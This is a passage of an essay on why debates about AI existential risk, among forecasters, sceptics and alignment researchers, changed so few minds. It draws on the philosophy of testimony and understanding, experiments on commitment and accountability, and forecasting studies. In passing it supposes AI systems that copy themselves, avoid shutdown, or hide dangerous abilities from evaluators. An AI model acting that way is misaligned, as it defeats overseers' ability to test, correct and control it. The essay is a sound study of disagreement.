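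With credences it isn't even clear what suspending judgement would mean. The groups in 2023 finished at 20% and 0.12%. Halfway between those percentages is about 10%. Halfway between the odds, counted in doublings, is

√(1/4 × 1/832) ≈ 1/58

or about 1.7%. The groups would first have to agree on which kind of halfway to use, and it isn't hard to guess which answer each would prefer.

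## Can understanding be passed on by telling?

An engineer tells a driver that the bridge ahead is unsafe. He believes her, and she is right, so he now knows it too and takes another road. But when his passenger asks what is wrong with the bridge, he can only say that an engineer warned him. To *understand why* it is unsafe, he would have to grasp how the reasons support that conclusion, well enough to judge another bridge for himself.

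Many philosophers doubt that she could give him this understanding the way she gave him the warning. Hazlett, in *Understanding and Testimony*, calls them pessimists. They accept that testimony, where the hearer believes something because the speaker said it, can pass on knowledge, but they deny that it can pass on understanding. If they are right, the people in the AI dialogues may have been trying to do something that talk can't do, however patient and honest they were.

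### The pessimists' argument

The argument goes like this:

1. To understand why something is so, you have to grasp how the reasons for it support it.
2. Grasping this is an ability.
3. Nobody acquires an ability just by taking someone's word for something.
4. So nobody comes to understand why something is so just by taking someone's word.

To support the first premise, *Testifying Understanding* (Boyd, 2017) quotes a case from the philosopher Duncan Pritchard. A father tells his young son that their house burned down because of faulty wiring. The explanation is true and the boy believes it, but he has no idea how faulty wiring could start a fire. Pritchard concludes that the boy doesn't understand why his house burned down.

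Myles Burnyeat, a historian of ancient philosophy, made a similar point about mathematics in a passage that Grimm (2019) quotes in *Transmitting Understanding and Know-How*. A pupil can know on the teacher's word that certain lines prove a theorem without seeing how they fit together. You can also take someone's word that seven plus five *must* equal twelve, but nobody else can see for you that it must.

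The second premise comes mainly from the philosopher Alison Hills, who describes grasping a connection as having it "under your control". She lists six abilities that this involves. Applied to the fire, they mean that someone who understands why the house burned down can:

- follow another person's explanation of the fire
- explain it in their own words
- conclude, on learning that the wiring is faulty, that a fire is likely
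- draw a similar conclusion in a similar case, such as a frayed cable in a neighbour's garage
- work out, on learning of the fire, that the wiring caused it
- find the right explanation of a similar fire somewhere else

To support the third premise, Hills points out that hardly anyone learns to swim or ride a bike from a textbook. Expert advice usually helps only people who also practise. Linda Zagzebski, another pessimist, thinks a good teacher can at most recreate the conditions that produce understanding and hope the student acquires it.

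The idea is at least as old as Plato's *Theaetetus*, in which Socrates describes a jury that reaches the right verdict on hearsay, about something only an eyewitness could know. Socrates says the jurors lack *episteme*, which most translators render as "knowledge". Burnyeat preferred "understanding", partly because we now think of knowledge as easy to pass on.

Burnyeat found the same idea in *De Magistro*, a dialogue in which Augustine argues that nobody learns from words. He took this to mean that a speaker can pass on information, but each hearer must work out alone how it fits together. In *Augustine on the Varieties of Understanding*, Nawar (2015) doubts this reading, because Augustine's own examples of knowledge include the fact that something looks white to me, and there is nothing to explain in that. According to Nawar, Augustine was asking partly how we form concepts, such as bird-catching,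 and partly how we get knowledge that can't be wrong. Trusting a witness never gives us that certainty, whether or not there is anything to explain.

The claim that no one can understand something for me is true but trivial. *Augustinian Learning and Understanding* (2001) compares it with "no one can feel my pain". Hazlett adds that no one can believe something for me either, yet I can still learn a great deal from what people tell me. Pessimists therefore have to show that understanding requires some further work that the speaker can't do.

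### Is understanding just more knowledge?

Sliwa (2015), in *Understanding and Knowing*, argues that it doesn't, because understanding is a kind of knowledge. In her view, you understand why something happened if and only if you know why it happened. Palmira, in *Defending Nonreductionism About Understanding*, describes the view as requiring a sufficient amount of this knowledge, which suggests that the boy has too little of it. His father could also tell him that damaged wires get hot and that hot wires can set wood alight, and after enough of this the boy would understand.

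This works well for the fire, but less well for Burnyeat's pupil. His teacher can tell him every line of the proof, and that each line follows from the ones before, and he may still not see why. He is much like Carroll's Tortoise, who accepted every statement Achilles offered and never drew the conclusion. Someone who agrees with Sliwa could say that the pupil doesn't yet know why the theorem is true. But then the teacher can't give him that knowledge by telling, which is most of what the pessimists claimed. Palmira rejects the view and argues that a person can have either understanding or knowledge without the other.

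Ordinary speech doesn't settle the question. Hazlett imagines an adult who has heard about the faulty wiring but can't see how it could start a fire. This person might say "I know it was the wiring, but I don't really know why the house burned down", or might just as naturally say that they understand why it burned down but not how the fire started.

Hazlett's own objection is that the abilities on Hills's list are results of understanding, not parts of it. People who understand why the climate is warming can predict what a new policy would do *because* they understand it. Knowledge also produces abilities, since anyone who knows something can draw the obvious conclusions from it. A speaker can't pass on that ability by testimony but can still pass on the knowledge. So even if nobody can pass on the abilities on Hills's list, it doesn't follow that nobody can pass on the understanding that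 produces them. This is a good objection to the argument as it stands, but it is less help to a speaker whose hearer has none of the abilities on the list, since that hearer doesn't understand, whether the abilities are parts of understanding or results of it.

The third premise also has exceptions. Hazlett borrows one from the chef Jacques Pépin. If you touch your thumb lightly with your index finger and press the muscle at the base of the thumb, it feels as firm as rare meat. Using your middle finger instead gives you medium rare, your ring finger medium, and your little finger well done. You can learn to test a steak from these few sentences, without any practice.

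### What the hearer has to bring

Pépin's instructions work because nearly everybody can already press a muscle and compare how two things feel. Boyd bases a general reply to the pessimists on this point. In baseball, a pitcher sometimes throws four bad balls on purpose, which lets the batter walk to first base. Someone who knows the game well can understand why after hearing only that this batter is excellent and the next one is poor. Someone who has never watched baseball would still have most of the reason to work out. A boxer who has spent years fighting right-handers may need to hear only that fighting a left-hander is the same, except that she must counter the left. In both cases the speaker supplies one piece of information, and the hearer fits it into connections she already understands.

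Pritchard would object that understanding is an achievement, and that hearing a sentence is not much of one. Boyd replies that a long putt is easy for Tiger Woods but is still an achievement, because he did the hard work earlier. If Boyd is right, much of an explanation's success depends on work the listener did years before the conversation. Hanson had spent those years on economics and Yudkowsky on the design of minds, so each was explaining things to someone who had prepared for a different subject.

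Grimm argues that knowledge also needs a prepared hearer. If a linguist tells you that phonemes can take variant allophones, you learn nothing unless you already have the concepts. And understanding is sometimes easy to pass on. Grimm was on a platform at Paddington Station when an announcer said that a passenger's illness had delayed the train. Everyone understood at once why it was late, because they already knew how trains and illness work. He thinks pessimists have compared easy examples of knowledge with hard examples of understanding, such as quantum mechanics. As Aristotle said, all teaching relies on something the pupil already knows.

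A pessimist may answer that the passengers understood very little. Grimm accepts this, but says that a little understanding is still understanding, just as a mild case of flu is still flu. This is a fair reply to the claim that nobody can ever pass on understanding. It is less encouraging for the AI dialogues, where nearly everyone began with at least a little understanding and the speakers were trying to deepen it.

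Even a well-prepared hearer may find an explanation unbelievable. Malfatti (2019), in *On Understanding and Testimony*, describes understanding a fact as fitting it into the web of everything else a person accepts. A fact can fail to fit because nothing else the person accepts would have led them to expect it, because it contradicts something they accept, or because it has no connection to the rest. Suppose an angel tells Isaac Newton in a dream that gravity is not a force but an effect of heavy bodies curving space and time. Newton believes it because he is religious, but he lacks the mathematics to use the idea, and it conflicts with physics that he has excellent reasons to accept. He gains a true belief but understands gravity no better than before.

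It is usually easier to fill a gap in such a web than to remove a contradiction, because removing a contradiction means giving up an existing belief. This may partly explain why readers of the 2021 conversations seem to have changed their views more than the specialists did. Many readers could add the new ideas to what they already knew, but Ngo would have had to stop demanding successful predictions from a theory before relying on it, and that demand affected his beliefs about much more than AI. This doesn't mean he should have dropped it, since an explanation can also fail to fit a person's beliefs because it is a bad explanation.

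Part of the philosophical dispute is about the word "transmit". Grimm asks whether you have given me a corkscrew if you hand me all its parts in a box. The more I have to assemble, the less you seem to have given me one. Gilbertson (2020), in *Understanding by Testimony*, notes that Malfatti has defended a definition of transmission loose enough to include understanding, without offering a positive argument that people can transmit it. For the AI dialogues, whether the hearer had the means to put together what they were told matters far more than whether we call this transmission.

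### Telling, arguing and training

The pessimists' third premise is only about taking someone's word, but participants in the dialogues usually gave arguments instead. According to Hazlett, if you believe something on testimony, you should drop it when you find out that the speaker isn't credible. You may also refer anyone who asks for evidence to the speaker, and blame the speaker if the belief turns out to be false. None of this applies when an argument has persuaded you. Suppose the engineer points to a crack that runs through one of the main beams, and the driver sees for himself that the beam couldn't hold a lorry. If he later learns that she never qualified as an engineer, the crack is still a good reason to believe that the beam couldn't hold one.

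Pessimists can extend their case to arguments, because following an argument also takes ability. Burnyeat's pupil had the whole proof in front of him and still didn't understand it. But this only explains why an argument *may* fail to produce understanding. A hearer with the right abilities can use an argument without trusting the speaker, which is why people who distrust each other still argue.

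Explaining is somewhere in between. Hazlett counts some of it as testimony, since the hearer often has to trust the explainer about how things are connected. But explaining takes much more than making statements. In one story, the film director Alfred Hitchcock explained suspense by comparing a bomb under a table that explodes, which is only a surprise, with one that doesn't. Explainers also ask questions, hear what the other person got wrong, and try again. The video calls of 2023 allowed this, but it was close to impossible in the slow comment threads of the 2022 tournament.

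In the 2023 study, one sceptic was influenced by Hinton's worry and so relied on testimony. Another became more worried after discussing instrumental convergence, and seems to have responded to an argument.

None of the exchanges offered much training, in which a learner tries problems set by a teacher and finds out which answers were wrong. If Hills is right that understanding needs practice, this was a serious omission. Yudkowsky came close to saying so when he mentioned homework exercises to Ngo. Some exercises would be easy to set, such as problems about money pumps, which have right answers. But whether a very capable AI would try to take over the world has no known answer to check a student's work against, so a student could practise on that question for years and learn only to agree with the teacher.

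### Why trust didn't do the job

If explaining is so hard, the participants could in principle have relied on trust instead. Boyd describes a tourist, Jenny, who arrives in Chicago and asks the first adult she meets for directions to the Sears Tower. She believes the directions, which are correct, and now knows the way, though she did almost none of the work herself. A sceptic could likewise have moved from 0.1% to 20% by believing a concerned researcher, without following any of the arguments.

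But someone who asks about AI risk is more like a tourist who has asked two people for directions and been pointed opposite ways. She can't learn the way from them unless she has some reason to think that one knows the city better. In 2023, the concerned group mostly looked to alignment researchers for guidance, and the sceptics to superforecasters. So pessimism about understanding, if it is correct, helps to explain why the dialogues achieved so little. Reasons were hard to pass on even between people who meant well, and the two groups didn't trust each other enough to take the easier route of accepting a conclusion on someone's word.

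This can't be the whole explanation if Boyd and Grimm are right about prepared hearers. The sceptics in 2023 had spent eight weeks with the case for concern, so they should have been able to understand a good deal. Either those weeks were the wrong preparation, or the sceptics understood the arguments and gave them little weight.

### Is a good summary enough?

The best evidence on this comes from the 2023 study. By the end, each group could list the other's main arguments fairly well. That tests the first two abilities on Hills's list, following an explanation and putting it into one's own words, but not whether people can reason from the explanation or apply it to a new case.

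The sceptics' one large omission was the claim that humanity's survival would require many things to go right. This omission suggests that the difference matters, because the claim determines how all the others combine. A driver might list everything wrong with a bridge, such as the rust, the cracked beam and the loose bolts, and still badly misjudge the danger because he didn't realise that any one of these faults would be enough to bring it down.

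A harder test would use new cases. The organisers could have asked each sceptic how a particular concerned participant would react if evaluators found that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid shutdown. Someone who knew only the list of arguments would probably predict more worry. But Ume would have become much less worried, because Ume expected a dangerous AI to hide such abilities. A sceptic who could predict that answer and give the reason would have shown much more understanding than a summary can show. The 2022 tournament did pay people to predict the other group's forecasts, but someone can learn that a group says 3% without knowing why.

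Someone who passed every such test might still be missing something. In *Can Testimony Generate Understanding?* (2019), Malfatti imagines Lilith, a science teacher who has to give a course on climate change. She reads the UN climate panel's reports and teaches them very well. On a school trip to the Alps, she could point to a glacier and explain why it will probably be gone in about a hundred years if people keep burning fuel as they do now. She can answer her pupils' questions and work out what would have happened without human beings. But she doesn't believe any of it herself. She thinks the warming is natural and will reverse by itself.

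Malfatti concludes that Lilith understands the *theory* of man-made climate change but not climate change itself. The theory is right, but she has never accepted it as an account of the world. Her pupils trust her and do accept it, so they may come to understand climate change even though their teacher doesn't. This is a second way testimony can lead to understanding, and it doesn't require the speaker to understand the subject.

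A sceptic who can state and apply the concerned side's arguments perfectly, and still puts the risk at 0.1%, could be in Lilith's position. But she could also be like someone who has studied astrology, can cast a horoscope correctly, and correctly believes that the planets don't affect anyone's character. Lilith and the astrology student both understand a theory and reject it. We can tell their cases apart only because we already know that climate scientists are right and astrologers are wrong. Hills says that you can't understand why something is so unless it *is* so. So if AI is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe, nobody understands why a catastrophe is likely, and the sceptic has missed nothing.

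### Did the speaker have any understanding to pass on?

Pessimists assume that a speaker understands something and ask whether she can pass that understanding on, so their argument doesn't help us decide whether she understands it.

People can easily be wrong about this, because false explanations can produce the same feeling of insight. Malfatti imagines a beginner in astronomy who is puzzled that some planets seem to stop and move backwards across the sky. Someone tells her that each of these planets circles the Earth while moving round a smaller circle of its own, called an epicycle. This fits everything else she knows, and she is no longer puzzled. She feels that she understands, and the person who told her may think so too, but planets don't have epicycles. She would also pass most of the tests on Hills's list, since she could explain the backward motion in her own words and apply the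 idea to another planet.

An onlooker who sees an expert fail to get a view across therefore can't be sure whether it is a real insight or a mistake. Suppose the onlooker starts out thinking these equally likely, and expects a mistaken idea to fail to convince an informed critic 95% of the time. If she also thinks that real insights usually get across, and fail only 20% of the time, then a failed explanation is strong evidence against the expert:

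0.20/0.95 ≈ 0.21, which takes her from 50% to about 17%

If she then reads the pessimists and decides that deep insights fail 80% of the time, the same failure tells her much less:

0.80/0.95 ≈ 0.84, which takes her from 50% to about 46%

The pessimists' argument can make a failed explanation count less against an expert, but the failure would support him only if real insights were harder to get across than mistakes. This may sometimes be true, since a simple falsehood can be more appealing than a complicated truth, but he would need separate evidence that it was true in his case.

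Hanson asked why Yudkowsky couldn't simply tell people his clues. One possible answer is that some understanding takes years to acquire and is lost when put into words for someone else. An astrologer could say the same, so this answer isn't evidence of real understanding. Malfatti suggests that people should judge their understanding by how well their beliefs guide them in practice, and treat failed predictions as a sign that something needs to change. She warns that success isn't proof, because we can get by in some areas of life without knowing how anything works. Ngo's request for predictions was still sensible, because a listener can check a prediction without sharing the understanding behind it.

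## Do public commitments stop people from changing their minds, or from saying so?

Someone who keeps publicly defending a position despite evidence against it may privately doubt it, or may have repeated it so often that they believe it. Their public statements sound the same either way, but someone who is only hiding doubts might admit them to a person they trust.

Arguing about AI in public for years may make people hold their beliefs more firmly and give new arguments too little weight. Or they may change their minds and keep quiet about it, in which case the change should show up when they can answer in private.

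### Writing the answer down first

*A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955) reports an experiment on what happens when people record an answer before they learn everyone else's. The psychologists Deutsch and Gerard showed 101 students a line and asked which of three others was the same length. The right answer was easy to see, but the students also learned what several other people had supposedly chosen, and in 24 of the 36 rounds those people all gave the same wrong answer.

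Some students sat with three actors and spoke their answers aloud. Others sat behind partitions, pressed buttons, and watched lights that seemed to show the others' choices. The table gives the results for students behind partitions, in groups of 11 to 13.

| What students did before seeing the others' answers | Average errors in the group's direction |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.92 |
| Wrote their answer on a toy pad and wiped it clean after each round | 3.90 |
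| Wrote it on an unsigned sheet that nobody would collect | 1.37 |
| Wrote it on a signed sheet for the experimenter | 1.38 |

The pad comes closest to a purely private commitment, because the students knew nobody else would see what they had written. It prevented about two errors, and the signed sheet prevented about four and a half. So commitment seems to work partly in private and partly through concern about what other people might think. The unsigned sheet did as well as the signed one, although it should have worked like the pad. Deutsch and Gerard guessed that ink on paper made students feel that others could see their answers.

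The experiment recorded what the students answered, which may not be what they believed. A student who pressed the wrong button may have known which line matched. The students who kept their answers despite the pressure were right, and Deutsch and Gerard pointed out that social pressure can support independent judgement as well as undermine it. If a sceptic or a concerned researcher keeps the same position, that alone doesn't show that anything has gone wrong.

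In another version, the experimenters told students behind partitions that they belonged to a team, and that the five most accurate of twenty teams would win theatre tickets. Despite the prize for accuracy, the students averaged 12.47 errors, more than twice as many as without a team. Seven of the fifteen said they felt obligated to the others. This gives some support to the 2022 tournament participant who blamed team identity for people's stubbornness.

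### Before and after taking a stand

Philip Tetlock, who later helped to design the 2022 tournament, wanted to know how commitment affects reasoning about questions that take more thought than matching lines. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, asked 325 people about four political issues, including the death penalty and a freeze on nuclear weapons. They promised some participants complete confidentiality and told others that they would have to justify their opinions to another participant in a taped conversation. About half wrote down their thoughts before stating a position, and the rest wrote them down afterwards.

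Coders then scored the thoughts from 1, for seeing only one side of an issue, to 7, for relating several perspectives to one another in complex ways.

| | Thoughts written before taking a position | Thoughts written after |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody to answer to | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Someone whose views they didn't know | 2.05 | 1.39 |

Expecting to justify their views made people think more openly if they hadn't yet taken a position, and more one-sidedly if they had. Taking a position in private made no clear difference to how they thought. This surprised Tetlock and colleagues, who had expected people to simplify their thinking to stay consistent even when nobody would question them. The differences were small on a seven-point scale, and the experiment didn't test whether the participants who thought more one-sidedly would have been harder to persuade later.

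In 1999 Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock reviewed the research on accountability, meaning the expectation of having to justify oneself to others. They concluded that people think most self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to answer to a well-informed audience that cares about accuracy and whose views they don't know. In an interview with Beck (2017), Tetlock said that once people have committed themselves, they "really hunker down and raise the defenses".

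In most of the AI exchanges, people committed to a view before discussing it, which is the less helpful order. Hanson and Yudkowsky had published their views before they debated, and each knew what the other thought. The 2022 tournament had everyone forecast alone before joining a team. That was sensible, because the 1955 experiment suggests that people who write down an answer first are less likely to follow a mistaken group, but it also gave everyone a forecast to defend. The 2023 sceptics had already defended their forecasts in that tournament, and the organisers had chosen them partly because they did it well.

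Tetlock and Mellers describe, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, people who are judged on results and defend a failed forecast by insisting that they were basically right and only wrong about the timing. This defence is sometimes true, and an argument about what AI will do by 2100 gives people many chances to use it.

### How strong is the effect?

In 1976, the psychologist Barry Staw published an experiment suggesting that people put more money into a failing project when they had chosen it themselves. Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues repeated it with 400 people in *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025). Participants imagined that a company had given $10 million to one of its two divisions. Some had made that choice themselves, and others read that another manager had made it. They then saw five years of results and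 divided another $20 million between the two. The table shows how much went to the division that received the first investment.

| | They had chosen it | Someone else had |
|---|---|---|
| It did well | $11.5 million | $9.0 million |
| It did badly | $8.4 million | $7.0 million |

People favoured their own earlier choice, as Staw had found, but the effect was larger after good results than after bad ones. If they had mainly been trying to justify a mistake, it should have been greatest after bad results. Even people who had chosen the failing division gave more than half of the new money to the other one. Dhanda and colleagues also repeated two related experiments about regret and did not reproduce either original result.

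Accountability is also an unreliable way to reduce bias. According to *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias* (2025), making people answer for their moral judgements did not reduce the influence of self-interest on those judgements, and a convincing theory of when accountability reduces bias "remains elusive". Commitment probably makes people somewhat harder to persuade, but on this evidence the effect seems too weak to explain by itself why the two groups of 2023 hardly got closer in eight weeks.

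### What happens to people who back down?

A post on Overcoming Bias, the blog that Hanson and Yudkowsky shared in 2008, attributes people's reluctance to concede to status. It argues that people treat a disagreement as a contest, which they win by persuading the other person. Someone who often wins earns trust on other subjects too, so conceding means losing more than one argument. People also bargain, accepting a little of the other side's view only if the other side accepts a little of theirs. The post recommends practising on unimportant questions and not taking a strong public position too early. Hanson and Yudkowsky's 2011 debate went against this advice, since the audience voted before and after, and Hanson won.

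But people may overestimate how bad backing down makes them look. John, Jeong and colleagues (2019), in *The self-presentational consequences of upholding one’s stance in spite of the evidence*, studied a pitch competition for entrepreneurs. Most entrepreneurs stuck to their position when the evidence went against them, although investors were more impressed by those who backed down.

One reason to be careful with this result is that Francesca Gino, a former Harvard professor, is one of the paper's four authors. Data Colada, a blog that checks published research for signs of false data, reported evidence of fraud in four of her other papers. One had already been retracted, and the blog reported that Harvard had asked for the retraction of the other three. Gino denies committing fraud, and the 2019 paper isn't one of the four. A project called Many Co-Authors asked all 143 of her co-authors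 where the data for each of their joint studies came from, but it publishes their answers without checking them. Research on politicians had a similar result to the 2019 paper, with people rating those who admit being wrong as warmer and more competent than those who refuse.

Scientists sometimes admit that they have changed their minds when they have a respectable way to do it. *Putting the Self in Self-Correction* (Rohrer, Tierney and colleagues, 2021) describes a project in which psychologists publicly stated that they had lost confidence in their own findings. The AI debates have had little like it. Christiano's bet with Yudkowsky came close, because Christiano wrote down beforehand how far he would move if he lost, so changing his mind after a loss would only mean keeping his word.

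### Yudkowsky's audience

An audience can also influence which possibilities a speaker considers. In the log of his 2021 discussion with Ngo, Yudkowsky explained why deep learning had surprised him. He mainly blamed himself for being influenced by an audience that was "nodding along very seriously" to Hanson's arguments. He had thought about how Hanson might be right and how to win the audience over, but too little about how reality might differ from his own beliefs in *either* direction. If he had been debating someone who expected faster progress than he did, he said, he might at least have considered that possibility and had a chance to be wrong about it.

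Yudkowsky stopped looking in the direction where his mistake was, but the audience doesn't seem to have made him hide a change of mind or defend something he doubted. Something similar happened in Tetlock's 1989 experiment, in which some participants expected to talk to a liberal or a conservative. If they had time to think first, they moved towards that person's views. They averaged 5.49 on a seven-point scale of liberal opinion when they expected a liberal and 4.37 when they expected a conservative, compared with 4.80 when they expected nobody. Without time to think first, they hardly moved. Tetlock and colleagues concluded that the people who moved had imagined how the other person saw the issue and taken on some of that view, rather than just saying what the person wanted to hear.

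Yudkowsky was explaining his own error thirteen years later, so he may have remembered events as neater than they were. But any public debate carries the risk that both sides will miss the same objection, because each prepares for the objections its opponent will raise and nobody else is there to raise others.

People also have other reasons for keeping quiet. In the same log, Yudkowsky said that if he had an overall probability that unexpected luck would save humanity, he probably wouldn't publish it, though he did give Ngo an upper limit. He also said that anyone who knew which breakthrough would lead to human-level AI should tell only a few carefully chosen people. An onlooker who notices a gap in someone's argument therefore can't be sure whether that person is protecting their reputation or withholding information they think is dangerous.

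### Two pioneers who changed their minds

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on deep learning. In May 2023 Hinton, then 75, announced that he had left Google so he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company. He told the New York Times that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. He also said part of him regretted his life's work.

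Bengio began speaking publicly about catastrophic risk at about the same time. He had known the arguments for years but didn't take them very seriously until after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. He has attributed the delay both to his belief that dangerous machines were far off and to psychology. He wanted to feel good about his work, and it is hard for someone who has spent decades on a technology to accept that it may be very dangerous.

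Bengio's account sounds much more like that of someone who resisted changing his mind than of someone who hid that he had. He describes looking away, rather than years of secret worry, and that would have made the arguments seem weaker to him than they were. He is judging his earlier self by his present view, though, and a sceptic could say that he was right the first time. Hinton may have done a little of both. He said his beliefs had changed recently, but he also felt freer to talk about them after leaving his employer.

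LeCun had much the same life's work at stake as Hinton and Bengio, and he still puts the risk at effectively zero, so the wish to think well of one's career can't by itself explain who changes their mind. Announcing a change of mind may also be riskier for others than it was for Hinton and Bengio, who were already among the most celebrated scientists in their field and gained an even larger audience with their new views. A young researcher who announced the same change might have had to worry about finding another job.

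### What does each camp have to lose?

Many people in the concerned camp work for organisations that exist because their donors think AI is dangerous. If they decided the danger was slight, they could lose their funding, jobs and perhaps some friends. Yudkowsky has spent more than twenty years on the problem, and the title of his book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes it hard for him to retreat quietly. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary added that if AI safety researchers are right, they are among the most important people in history, which gives their work an almost religious meaning. The reader thought superforecasters had much less to lose by deciding the risk was 2% or 3% rather than one in a thousand.

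That seems right about money and careers, but it slightly understates the superforecasters' reasons not to change their minds. Going from 0.1% to 2% multiplies the odds by about 20, so a superforecaster who made that change would be admitting to a very large error on a very important question. Superforecasters are also known for not getting carried away by dramatic stories, so one who came to believe such a story might reasonably wonder what the others would think.

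Sceptics who build AI have more at stake, since their salaries and shares may depend on its success and they may feel, as Bengio described, that their work does good. For a long time AI researchers could also damage their standing by sounding worried, because many of their colleagues associated AI risk with science fiction. Some may therefore have kept quiet about their fears, just as some people in the safety community may now keep quiet about their doubts.

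The concerned also have a very strong reason to want to be wrong. Someone who gives AI a 25% chance of killing everybody should be delighted to learn that the true figure is 0.1%, even if it hurts their career. If their grants count as a powerful motive, their wish to stay alive should count too.

### Did people move more when they could answer anonymously?

If concern for their reputation mainly stops people from *admitting* they have changed their minds, private or pseudonymous forecasts should change much more than public statements. The two forecasting studies provide a rough test of this.

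In both the 2022 and 2023 studies, a participant could have changed their forecast tenfold without the public finding out. In 2022 most participants used anonymous usernames, and the organisers published the results mainly as group medians. Teammates could see one another's forecasts and explanations, but often didn't know who had written them. The 2023 participants were less anonymous to one another, since they met on video calls and some knew that most other people's forecasts were higher than their own. But the published accounts call them by aliases such as Blake and Yael.

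Few participants changed their minds, and the medians of the less worried groups barely moved in either study. If fear of public embarrassment had been holding back a large change of mind, that change should have shown up in these results.

A few participants in 2023 made big changes to their forecasts, including the sceptic who multiplied theirs by ten. This suggests that the study was a fairly safe place to change a forecast.

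Still, this is weaker than a real experiment. Pseudonyms protect people from strangers, but the sceptics may have cared more about what the other sceptics thought. Nor can a pseudonym protect anyone from their own wish to be consistent. In 1955 partitions reduced errors only from 7.08 to 5.92 among students who hadn't written anything down, far less than writing an answer first did. (Many of the students behind partitions hadn't realised that they were anonymous, so the true effect may be larger.)

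A better test would randomly assign participants to give their final forecasts either under their own names or by secret ballot. If only the secret forecasts changed, people would be hiding their changes of mind. If both sets of forecasts stayed the same, either participants' beliefs would have hardened or they would have found the arguments weak. Neither study made this comparison.

Reputation may also have subtly affected the reasons people gave. It is less embarrassing to say that events changed your mind than that your opponent did. The concerned participants who lowered their forecasts because the public and politicians were paying attention had a good reason. But if a sceptic's argument had also contributed, they had little incentive to mention it, and the organisers had no way to find out.

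On the whole, the studies are evidence against the idea that people privately changed their minds a lot but didn't say so publicly. They provide much less evidence about well-known people who have written books, founded institutes or run AI companies, because hardly any took part.

### Waiting for one's peers

Participants in the 2023 study also said how they would react if other people changed their minds. For both groups, a change of mind among their own peers was one of the most informative events that could happen by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute took this as a sign of how much beliefs about AI depend on the groups people belong to.

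Deutsch and Gerard designed their experiment to separate *informational* influence, where you treat another person's opinion as evidence about the world, from *normative* influence, where you go along because other people expect you to. A superforecaster who raises her estimate because other superforecasters have raised theirs may be reasoning well, since they have good records and may have noticed something she missed. Or she may be uncomfortable being the only one left at 0.1%.

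The participants probably had evidence in mind. They used aliases and were telling researchers what they would believe in an imaginary future, so they had little reason to please anyone. One sceptic also doubled a forecast because most other people's forecasts were higher, which was a move towards people outside the sceptic's own camp.

On the other hand, each camp mainly planned to follow its own members. If sceptics were simply deferring to people with good records, they should also have been willing to learn from AI experts, whose short-run forecasts in 2022 were about as accurate overall as the superforecasters'. But the median sceptic would have learned nothing from alignment researchers changing their minds. Sceptics may have had a sensible reason for this, such as suspecting that people become alignment researchers because they are already worried. We would also expect the same result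 if people listened mostly to those whose respect they wanted.

Even honest deference can go wrong when everyone defers to everyone else. Suppose a superforecaster treats each colleague who raises their estimate as a separate piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2. If five colleagues do so, she multiplies her odds by

2⁵ = 32

But if one of them had a good reason and the other four copied that person, she has seen only one piece of evidence and should have multiplied her odds by about 2.

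People can also change their minds without saying so. Suppose ten sceptics have all privately become more worried, but each will say so only after two others have. Nobody goes first, so each sees nine colleagues who seem not to have moved and takes this as a reason to doubt their own change of mind. To an onlooker, they would look the same as ten people whom the arguments had failed to move, although a secret ballot would quickly reveal the difference.

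## When has discussion of AI risk changed minds?

Calling the four exchanges failures assumes that discussion usually changes more minds. There are several cases to compare them with, though most come from studies with weak designs.

### People who are new to the arguments

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares gave a public talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes, using objections he had collected from colleagues and people in AI safety. One objection was that language models may be better able than earlier kinds of AI to understand what people want, because they learn from human writing. The audience then asked questions for another 13 minutes.

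*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports anonymous polls from an event that about 180 people attended, 89 of whom answered both before and after. The polls asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that companies continue developing it largely unimpeded. Respondents chose one of seven ranges, and the mean, calculated from the midpoints of the ranges, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

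| How much they had heard of the arguments before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The groups had started with similar estimates, so the newcomers weren't simply catching up. The bottom row is much weaker evidence than it looks, because 20% of ten experts is two people. If people who change their estimates are equally likely to raise or lower them, two people will both lower theirs a quarter of the time.

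Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only in the second poll, which could have exaggerated the pattern. Someone surprised by several arguments might have realised how little they knew before, and called themselves a beginner because the talk had moved them. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and Soares was both the speaker and an author of the study. Nobody polled the audience again later, so it is unknown whether the change lasted. Even under these favourable conditions, 61% chose the same range both times.

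Private conversations may have had a longer-lasting effect. In early 2022 Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, nearly all chosen from those who had submitted papers to two leading conferences. Gates asked what they thought of the main arguments for concern about AI, including instrumental convergence. Only 41% had heard of AI alignment. Thirty said at some point in the interview that AI as capable as a person would never arrive, although nine of those thirty also estimated when it would.

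Five or six months after the interviews, 82 of the 86 people Gates contacted replied to a follow-up. Of these, 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it led them to do something new at work. That is an impressive result for one conversation, but there was no comparison group and the follow-up relied on people's own accounts. A "lasting effect" could also mean anything from new worry to a firmer belief that the worry is silly. During the interviews, 24 of the 58 people who answered the question said they had changed their mind about something, though Gates tended not to ask those who seemed unmoved or annoyed.

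### A vote before and after

In June 2023, an audience voted before and after a formal debate on whether AI research and development poses an existential threat. Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that it does, a view Bengio had only recently come to hold. LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued that it doesn't. Before the debate, 92% of the audience said it might change their minds. The share who agreed with Bengio and Tegmark fell from 67% to 64%.

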